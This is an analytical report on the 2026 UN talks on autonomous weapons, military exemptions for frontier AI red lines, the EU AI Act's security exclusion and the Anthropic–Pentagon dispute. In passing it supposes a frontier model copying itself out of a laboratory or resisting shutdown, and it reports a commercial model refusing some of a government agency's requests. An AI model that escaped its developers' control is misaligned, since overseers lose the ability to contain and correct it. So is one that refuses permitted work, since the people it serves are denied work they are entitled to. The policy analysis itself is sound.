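Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States, Russia and Israel all argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate argued that this law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that there are no convincing grounds for "preventive additional restrictions", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

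Defence opponents of new rules make a reasonable argument that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. A commander may not use any weapon, autonomous or not, that cannot meet these requirements. Opponents conclude that a new treaty would either repeat the law or ban weapons that an army could use lawfully.

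The main reply is that general rules leave too much open to interpretation. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that several paragraphs of a draft text largely repeated humanitarian law, and it asked for more specific prohibitions, including one on systems that target people. Austria warned in September that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

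Existing law also differs between states. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are legal, but Turkey and the United States are not parties. A United Nations transcript records Turkey telling the CCW's expert group that it would conduct such reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. The Pentagon reviews new weapons as a matter of policy, which it can change. So the reply that a treaty could add something seems right, although a treaty might not change much for armies that already review their weapons carefully.

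Some governments have also argued that it is too early to define autonomous weapons. In a 2017 working paper, Russia complained that diplomats had no working examples to discuss. A premature definition could cover missile defences that navies have used for decades, or miss weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

The objection that states don't know what they are discussing has lost much of its force. Armies have already used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, Le Poidevin reported, and in September the expert group agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was built for. Turkey insisted that the description leaves room for different understandings later. States still disagree about which of these weapons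 to prohibit.

Some states also argue that autonomy may spare civilians. The United States gave examples in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Munitions can deactivate themselves if they miss their target, and software can help a commander notice civilians. A robot under attack can also wait before firing, because no soldier's life depends on shooting first. Russia's delegate likewise spoke of "big advantages" that could significantly reduce the harm weapons do.

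Critics can accept all these examples and still want rules. A treaty could permit self-deactivating munitions while prohibiting weapons that search for and attack people. Greater accuracy per strike also doesn't guarantee less total harm. If autonomy halves the number of civilians killed per strike but makes strikes so cheap that an army carries out three times as many, civilian deaths rise by half. The US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

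The remaining argument is that rivals would ignore a ban. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, opposed a ban in its 2021 final report partly because it expected that Russia and China would not keep their promises to comply. This is probably the strongest military argument, because autonomy gives an army an advantage. A drone that can find its own target keeps working after jamming has cut its radio link, so an army that gave up such drones while its rivals kept them could lose battles.

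Supporters of a treaty answer that states can violate any law of war, and that a clear rule at least gives others grounds to condemn and punish violations. They also point out that many proposals would regulate most autonomous weapons and ban only some. Neither answer would fully reassure a government at war, but such proposals would require it to give up less.

### What the expert group agreed in September

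The expert group met in formal sessions for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. A United Nations (2025) document repeats its mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

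In den Bosch called the result "monumental". The elements include the working description, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. The group also accepted that people must be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

The text had been stronger until the last day of negotiations. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed three safeguards:

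- a requirement that the weapons operate predictably and reliably
- a requirement to take ethical considerations into account when using them
- human review, before a strike, of military targets that an AI system has identified

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the rule on target review. Negotiators made the changes in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

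Tan's report comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in making the United States look bad. But the Post relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, and Austria complained publicly a few days later that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

The deletions are hard to reconcile with the argument that autonomy protects civilians. Weapons that are more precise than human soldiers should be able to meet a reliability requirement. American and Russian lawyers may have thought that "predictable" and "reliable" were too vague to apply, especially to systems that learn, but negotiators could have defined the words instead of deleting them.

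### How many states wanted a binding rule

States at the review conference (16 to 21 November) decided by consensus and did not vote on a treaty, so there is no official count of supporters. News reports agree that most of the 128 parties wanted to negotiate binding rules, but other counts of support vary depending on the question asked.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counted the states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. The International Committee of the Red Cross reported a similar number. The strictest test of support was a statement of 22 October, whose signatories, led by Ireland, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) describes the statement. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a higher count in *98 States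 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

| Count | What the states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, August | Negotiations based on the expert group's text | More than 70, including 66 CCW parties |
| Irish-led statement, 22 October | A strict mandate with a timetable for 2027 | 50 |
| Stop Killer Robots, during the conference | A legally binding instrument | 98 |
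| The Guardian, as Bot Mutiny summarises it | New law on autonomous weapons | More than 100 |

The campaign has a reason to count as many supporters as it can, and its total of 98 states may include some that are not parties to the CCW. If all 98 were parties, they would make up about three quarters of the membership. It is safe to conclude that a clear majority supported a binding rule in principle, but fewer had committed to a timetable.

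### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The most detailed published account of what followed is by Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. He describes the wording growing weaker in steps:

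| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
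| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2 a.m. version. The majority had already given up the promise of a binding protocol by then, so Russia was refusing to negotiate even something that might never become law.

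The United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. It prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that the United States wanted five years to agree on a mandate, while she thought states could negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold describes Russia and the United States gradually weakening the text throughout the week. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while American delegates were seeking a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, since American resistance probably helped to weaken the text earlier in the week and Russia alone seems to have forced the last changes.

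The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) described the outcome as two more years of talks without a treaty mandate.

The verb may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee produced a binding treaty, but everyone knew from the start that the product would be a convention. The CCW parties have left open whether their own instrument will be binding, and any one of them can block it.

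The expert group's new mandate is to write an instrument, a step beyond its old mandate to write elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could also look half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

### Governments and their defence ministries

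All this shows which governments objected, but it is much weaker evidence of who inside those governments wanted them to object. Each state presents a single position in Geneva, usually through diplomats, and rarely publishes the instructions it gives them.

The ten or so lawyers on each side in September could have worked for a foreign ministry, a defence ministry or both. In November, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any agreement to "negotiate", but the delegates who told Løvold this in the corridors suspected a tactic. Even if Moscow had not given authorisation, that decision could have come from the foreign ministry, the defence ministry or the Kremlin.

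The best clue about the American position fits the theory of defence opposition poorly. In 2023 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons, and Tan reports that several of its provisions resembled the safeguards that American diplomats removed from the UN text in September. By then, the US defence department had accepted similar rules for itself for three years. American diplomats may have objected mainly to making those rules international, which would let other governments hold the United States to them.

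They may also have wanted to keep Washington free to loosen the directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September. The White House issued the order, but that doesn't show who asked for it. The Pentagon is involved in the issue too, having set up its own working group on autonomous weapons.

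American votes at the UN also suggest that a president can change the country's position on autonomous weapons without any change in what the Pentagon wants. The United States supported General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024, then voted against one in 2025, after Trump had returned to office. The needs of the American armed forces cannot have changed that much in a year. However, the 2025 resolution went further towards negotiations than the earlier ones, which may explain part of the change.

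Defence ministries sometimes oppose a treaty openly, as the American Joint Chiefs of Staff did with the Mine Ban Treaty in the 1990s. For autonomous weapons, the public record supports only the claim that certain military powers, above all Russia and the United States, weakened or blocked the rules. Their defence ministries may well have been behind this, since the arguments against the rules are mostly military, but nobody outside those governments can currently show that they were.

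### Military powers that were open to a treaty

A strong army is not enough to make a state oppose rules on autonomous weapons. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are central, was among the European states that expressed support for a new protocol or a willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report. China and Iran did so too. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, told the conference that its decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Italy, Brazil and Mexico signed the Irish-led statement.

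Some of this support carries little risk, because a state that expects Russia to block a treaty can support it without expecting to be bound by it. China's proposed ban would also restrict it little. Its 2018 position paper described the weapons to be banned so narrowly, with features such as being impossible to stop once started, that a ban would affect few weapons that any army wants. In September 2026 its delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus.

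Ukraine is a better counterexample because its soldiers would lose the most from a badly written rule. But it depends on European governments that want a treaty. Its willingness to accept a protocol shows that a government at war can consider binding rules, but doesn't show that it would accept a particular ban or sign strict rules.

Reports conflict on where France and Germany stood. Both countries signed the October statement calling for a strict negotiating mandate. A month later, the Guardian listed them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that resisted new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have changed their positions, or wanted negotiations while hoping for a softer result. Britain's position was more consistent. In September it asked for a way forward that could "command broad support", and it did not sign the October statement.

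Industry interests, as well as military needs, may explain some of the opposition. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, told the expert group that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities".

### What would carry over to frontier AI

A rule on autonomous weapons in the CCW concerns only what armed forces do, so a military exemption would leave it with nothing to regulate. The diplomats in Geneva therefore couldn't offer the objectors one. A red line on frontier AI could exempt armed forces and still bind companies. The failure in Geneva is evidence about rules that bind armed forces, but it doesn't show that states would accept a rule that exempts them.

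The consensus rule also limits the comparison. Russia could block 127 other states in the CCW, but states could negotiate a frontier AI agreement in a forum without a veto and leave Russia out. Russia's absence would weaken that agreement less than it would weaken one on autonomous weapons, because Russia has a large army but no leading frontier AI developer. A frontier AI agreement could still cover nearly all the most capable models without Russia, but not without the United States.

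Each objection from Geneva would apply differently to frontier AI:

| Objection | To a red line that binds armed forces | To a red line that exempts them |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law is enough | Strong for limits on targeting; weak for system limits, which also apply in peacetime | No longer applies |
| Definitions are premature | Still applies, for example to "self-improvement" | Still applies, and negotiators must define "military" as well |
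| Autonomy can spare civilians | Applies to targeting; hardly applies to systems that nobody can shut down | No longer applies, though companies can claim civilian benefits |
| Rivals would ignore the rule | Still applies | No longer applies to the army's own restraint, but rivals' armies may lawfully do the same |
| States should control their own AI | Still applies | Still applies |
| Developers would have to share code or data | Applies strongly if there are inspections | Still applies to companies, including those that supply armies |

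The objection about rivals is the hardest to answer with an exemption, because an exemption frees both sides' military laboratories. A ministry that mainly fears its rivals' programmes therefore gains much less from one than a ministry that mainly wants freedom for its own.

Turkey asked the expert group in Geneva to record that nothing in its report requires states to share source code or training data. This concern would matter more for frontier AI, because an agreement with serious inspections might require such sharing, as MIRI's draft does for some training runs. Exempting state laboratories would not resolve the concern unless the exemption also covered the armed forces' commercial suppliers.

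A military exemption would also not address the wider American objection to international rules, which Trump repeated in Shenzhen. It might still help win the support of a later president who was open to rules on civilian AI but unwilling to apply them to the armed forces.

The expert group's working description of autonomous weapons is another reason an exemption would be hard to draft. In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on what a weapon was designed for or its primary function. This presumably makes it harder for a state to evade the description by declaring that it built a weapon for something else. Most proposed system limits for frontier AI also depend on what a system can do. An exemption for military purposes would bring back the purpose test the group rejected, and negotiators would have to apply it to general-purpose models, which have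 no single purpose.

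## Whether civilian and military frontier AI can be separated

An exemption for military AI works only if someone can tell which AI is military. That is hard with frontier models, because a company may sell the same model to banks, hospitals and intelligence services.

### Why some dual-use technologies resist arms control

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but states have still agreed to limit many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two measures to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies but not others.

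Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. When military and civilian uses look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

Integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, determines how much an inspection reveals. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to check a limit on battleships also see other naval and commercial vessels, whereas inspectors who visit a nuclear power programme learn little about the rest of a country's forces.

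Combining the two measures gives four sets of prospects for an agreement:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Possible with restricted inspections, as with aircraft and warships | A "dead zone", as with drones, cyber weapons and space capabilities |

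Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone, where detecting violations required more inspection, but inspection would have exposed too much other information.

Military frontier models are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge a technology's distinguishability by its physical characteristics, development, deployment and speed of conversion. Physically, a model is a file of numbers that runs on the same chips for military and civilian users. Developers usually train one large model and then adapt it, so the civilian and military versions share most of their development. Deployment is easier to distinguish, because armed forces keep classified networks apart from ordinary cloud services, but an outsider can't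 see what is running on either.

Conversion can also be quick. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes a small civilian example. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Changing what a model will do for a particular customer is a routine adjustment, unlike converting a merchant ship into a warship.

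Civilian and military frontier AI are highly integrated, and increasingly so. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and contractors have built it into products they sell to the government. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports similar ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its systems and allowed 180 days to do it. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The removal finished late because several systems had Claude built into them, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean-language summary of a BBC report.

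This places frontier models in the dead zone, with two reservations. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that are neither weapons nor weapon platforms, and a general-purpose model by itself is neither. Cyber weapons are probably the closest comparison in their data. Their theory also assumes all else is equal, so sufficiently frightened states might accept inspections that it predicts they would reject.

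Some military AI is easier to separate from civilian AI than a frontier model is. Software that guides one type of missile has few uses and no civilian market. An exemption for such software would be easy to define but of little use to a ministry that wants freedom to train frontier models.

Vaynman and Volpe considered agreements that limit military technology and leave civilian technology alone. A red line with a military exemption does the reverse, so the likely deception is to label civilian work as military. Checking the label would require an outsider to look inside a military programme, which the exemption is supposed to prevent.

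Inspectors have to sort models by purpose because military models are exempt. A system limit that binds everyone avoids this difficulty. If nobody may build a model that copies itself without permission, an inspector who finds one doesn't need to know whether it was built for military use. Finding it would still be hard, and the search could still expose secrets.

### Four cases under the EU rule

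The EU's AI Act exempts systems by purpose, and recital 24 explains how the exemption should apply when a system has more than one user or passes from one user to another.

If a company trains a model only for a European army, the EU AI Act does not apply to that system, and nobody has to certify in advance that its purpose is exclusively military. The supplier states what the system is for, and a regulator who doubted the statement would need to see contracts that are probably secret.

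If the police later use the same model, the Act applies, whether they use it "temporarily or permanently". Under recital 24, the police themselves must make sure that the system complies, unless it already does. This is hard for a police force that did not build the model and may not be allowed to see how the army's supplier trained it.

Some of the Act's bans would also come too late. The Act bans AI tools that create or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping facial images. Police who only searched a database that an intelligence service had already compiled this way would arguably not break the ban, though they might well break data protection law.

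Models made for national security can easily move into civilian use. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. That August, Anthropic and the US federal purchasing agency announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to civilian departments, Congress and the courts as well. A similar agreement in the EU would bring the models under the AI Act, because their purpose would no longer be exclusively national security.

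Unlike the police, an intelligence service is exempt from the Act when it uses a commercial model, "with or without modification" of the product. The supplier still has duties for the version it sells to everyone else. If the supplier makes a separate version only for intelligence services, that system can fall outside the Act entirely, although the duties for the underlying general-purpose model probably still apply.

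A separate version for military or national security use may well have weaker safeguards. Safeguards on Anthropic's commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The monitoring in Claude Gov can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. A European equivalent of Claude Gov would be the version exempt from the EU AI Act.

A company that sells the same product to armies and civilians must make it comply with the Act, but it could avoid the duties for military sales by splitting the product in two. A shipbuilder would need a second production line to do this, while a software company may need little more than a second name, some extra model training and a separate contract. Limiting the exemption to products that are "exclusively" military therefore keeps mixed products under the Act, but also gives companies a reason to split them.

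In all these cases, a model's status depends on who buys it and how they use it. This works for a use limit, because the prohibited act happens when someone uses the system, but it works poorly for a system limit that applies during training, when the model has no users yet. The only evidence of purpose then is the developer's own statement, and a general-purpose model could fit almost any stated purpose. A model could also try to copy itself out of a laboratory before it has a buyer.

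### Who decides what national security covers

The police are a harder case when they are pursuing terrorists, because they can then claim to be protecting national security. The EU Court of Justice describes national security as covering the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population. The European Commission adopted this description in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices.

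The description comes from *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 ruling on laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the EU treaties made national security their sole responsibility. The Court held that a measure did not fall outside EU law just because its purpose was to protect national security. EU law applied when a state ordered telecoms companies to process data, although what a state did itself, without imposing duties on companies, could still fall outside it. In *Privacy International*, decided the same day, the Court applied this to British orders that made companies hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies.

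The Court also held that a threat to national security must be serious, genuine, and either present or foreseeable. A government facing such a threat may order general retention of communications data, but only for a limited period and subject to review by a court or independent body whose decision is binding. In a 2022 case about the Irish police, the Court rejected the Commission's argument that particularly serious crime could count as a threat to national security. A police force therefore cannot avoid the AI Act by citing the seriousness of a crime such as murder.

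EU legislators seem to have learned from the 2020 rulings, in which the Court brought telecoms companies back under EU law by distinguishing their activities from the state's own. The AI Act's exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so judges could not easily use that distinction to bring a company with an intelligence contract under the Act. They could still ask whether the company's work was really, and exclusively, for national security.

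The Court has separated military from civilian activities within a single soldier's job. In a 2021 case brought by a former Slovenian soldier who claimed overtime for guard duty, it held that EU rules on working time do not cover military operations or operational training, but may cover other service, including some guard duty. A similar approach to AI would exempt an army's targeting system but not its payroll software. The French government strongly objected to the ruling as an intrusion into defence, which suggests that armed forces would also object if a foreign body tried to sort their AI into military and civilian.

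Judicial review does not necessarily change what governments do. After *La Quadrature du Net*, France's highest administrative court allowed general data retention to continue because of the threat to national security, provided the government regularly reassessed that threat. The government then ordered retention for one year and renewed the order when it expired. The Court of Justice had made the exception temporary, but a government could keep extending it as long as it kept finding a serious threat.

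### The Russian transit case

Outside the EU, the best-known ruling on a security exception is the 2019 World Trade Organization (WTO) decision on Russian transit restrictions. From 2016, Russia limited the road and rail transport of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and argued that the WTO panel could not review its decision. The United States, as a third party, also argued that the exception was self-judging, meaning that each state decides for itself when it applies.

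The panel divided the decision between the member and the judges:

- Judges decide objectively whether there is a war or other emergency in international relations. Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves.
- The member defines its essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
- The member judges whether its action is necessary, as long as the action has some plausible connection to the emergency.

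Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 had been such an emergency. In 2022, by contrast, other WTO panels using this approach ruled against the United States, finding that no emergency justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States denied that a panel could review its national security decisions and appealed to the WTO's appeals body. That body had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took effect.

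These cases suggest that a red line should set objective conditions for its exemption and name a reviewer to check them. They also show that this works best among states that already accept the reviewer. EU governments are used to the Court of Justice ruling against them. The United States, which would be the most important party to an agreement on frontier AI, has resisted outside review of its security claims even in trade disputes over steel.

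### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 American courts had to decide how far they could question a national security claim about a frontier model. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms to let military customers conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence. It kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, but these were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

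For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the two limits as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the $200 million agreement in July 2025. That autumn, however, it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording for every Pentagon contract for AI services.

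Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in emails that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

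The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how armed forces use a lawful product. According to Anthropic's undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling production in the national interest, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. In court, the government defended the label by saying it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models".

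The Pentagon had a reasonable point about democratic control, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. It is harder to see how Claude could be both a danger to military systems and essential enough to commandeer.

The government issued the label under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon could buy from someone else but could not punish the company across the government and its contractors for the company's public criticism. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

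The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the label under the other law in September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the judges considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. In April the same court had refused to suspend the label, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

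Judges drew opposite conclusions from the fact that Claude is a black box. In California, this counted against the government, because every other such model is equally opaque and so it gave no reason to single out Anthropic. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, it seemed to help the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and that Judge Gregory Katsas worried it might not work as the government wanted. If unpredictability is enough to make a model a security risk, the government could apply the supply-risk label to any frontier model.

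CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had described a different kind of threat.

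On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

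The dispute shows the risk of writing an exemption into an international red line that lets governments decide what counts as national security. Even in a country with strong courts, judges disagreed about whether they could examine the government's national security claim. The dispute is weaker evidence about limits on how AI systems themselves behave, because the Pentagon objected to a company restricting how the Pentagon used Claude, and nothing in the agreed facts suggests that it wanted a model that ignores orders or resists being shut down.

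### When every frontier model is a security asset

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, both commercial products. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls these arrangements a licensing system in practice, although President Trump's June order on reviewing frontier models disclaims any licensing requirement.

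The June action showed that the US government regards the strongest commercial models as a matter of national security, whoever the customer is. It did not turn Anthropic's models into military systems, since export controls have long applied to dual-use goods, and a government can restrict a machine tool without regarding its manufacturer as part of the army. But if a red line exempted everything that touches national security, a government that regards commercial models this way could exempt its whole frontier AI industry.

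Whether the exemption would swallow the rule depends on its wording:

| Wording of the exemption | Could it cover an ordinary commercial frontier model? |
|---|---|
| Systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, as in the EU's AI Act | Hardly, as long as the developer also sells the model to the public |
| Activities related to protecting national security interests, as in the Council of Europe convention | Yes, if the government argues that leading in AI protects the country |
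| Action a state considers necessary in an international emergency, as in the trade agreement | Only during an emergency, if someone can review the claim |
| Everything done by armed forces and their contractors | Yes, for any company with a defence contract |

An exemption for contractors would be especially wide in the United States, where leading AI companies already have agreements with the Pentagon. Drafters could avoid this by exempting only the work a company does under a defence contract. They would also need to distinguish work that a state commissions for its security from work that merely concerns its security. The June models were the second kind, because Anthropic had built them for customers in general and the government intervened because it was worried about where they might go.

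The June action is somewhat encouraging for supporters of red lines, because a government that can make a company withdraw its best models can presumably also make it respect a ban on self-copying systems. Treating frontier AI as a security matter gives the state more power to enforce a limit, but also more reason to seek an exemption. The Commerce Department acted at its own discretion, whereas an international red line would require it to act even when it would prefer to let a domestic company continue.

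States could also separate facilities instead of models. Under a 2006 plan that accompanied its nuclear agreement with the United States, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international safeguards and kept the rest outside. A state could likewise declare certain data centres military and leave all others under the red line. Other governments would at least know how large the exempt sector was. Unlike a reactor, however, a model can be copied from a civilian data centre to a military one and trained further there. States would therefore have to limit the computing power at military sites, which few armed forces would readily accept.

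The word "exclusively" seems the best protection against an exemption so broad that it defeats the rule, but it works only while companies keep selling their best models to the public. A government might decide that a model was too dangerous for general release and reserve it for its own agencies. The model would then have an exclusively national security purpose, and the exemption would cover it because it was so dangerous. A drafter could prevent this by exempting only military use of a model and applying limits on training and testing to every developer. Inspectors would then not have to decide what a half-trained model is for, but a ministry with its own frontier laboratory would lose the exemption it would most want.

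## How earlier treaties with and without military exemptions fared

Earlier agreements on civil aviation, nuclear security, climate and mercury exempted armed forces, while the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines covered them. The treaties with exemptions have slightly fewer members on average, the opposite of what we would expect if exemptions encouraged countries to join. Great-power membership differs between the two groups mainly because of the mine ban, which the United States, China and Russia have never joined.

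### Civil aviation and nuclear material

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, has 193 parties, which is nearly every country. Article 3 limits it to civil aircraft and excludes state aircraft, meaning those "used in military, customs and police services". The trade publisher FlightGlobal counts a little over 50,000 military aircraft in service, more than the world's airlines fly, though airliners spend far more time in the air.

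The exemption has limits. A military aircraft may not enter another country's airspace without permission, and governments must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft. A red line could similarly let militaries set their own standards but require them to consider the safety of others, although "due regard" is so vague that a breach would be hard to prove.

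Even in aviation, the boundary between civil and state aircraft has caused some trouble. The *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* from ICAO, the UN agency that the convention created, recounts a complaint by the international pilots' federation that states did not apply Article 3 uniformly. The pilots were worried about crews who fly military, police or customs missions that look like ordinary air transport.

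The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which requires states to guard such material against theft, excludes much more of its subject matter. It opened for signature in 1980 and at first dealt mainly with peaceful material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended it to domestic use and storage, but only for "peaceful purposes", according to OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The amended text explicitly excludes material "used or retained for military purposes". The convention has 165 parties, of which 138 had also joined the amendment by October 2025, Energy Jobline (2025) reported. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the convention does not provide for inspections.

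IPFM, an independent group of nuclear experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world has about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material. About 1,240 tonnes of it, or 69 percent, is in weapons or available for them. About a decade ago, *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, by Lugar and Bieniawski, gave the military share as 83 percent. Most of the difference is probably due to definitions. Lugar and Bieniawski counted everything that governments class as military, whereas IPFM leaves out material that states have reserved for naval reactors or promised not to use in weapons.

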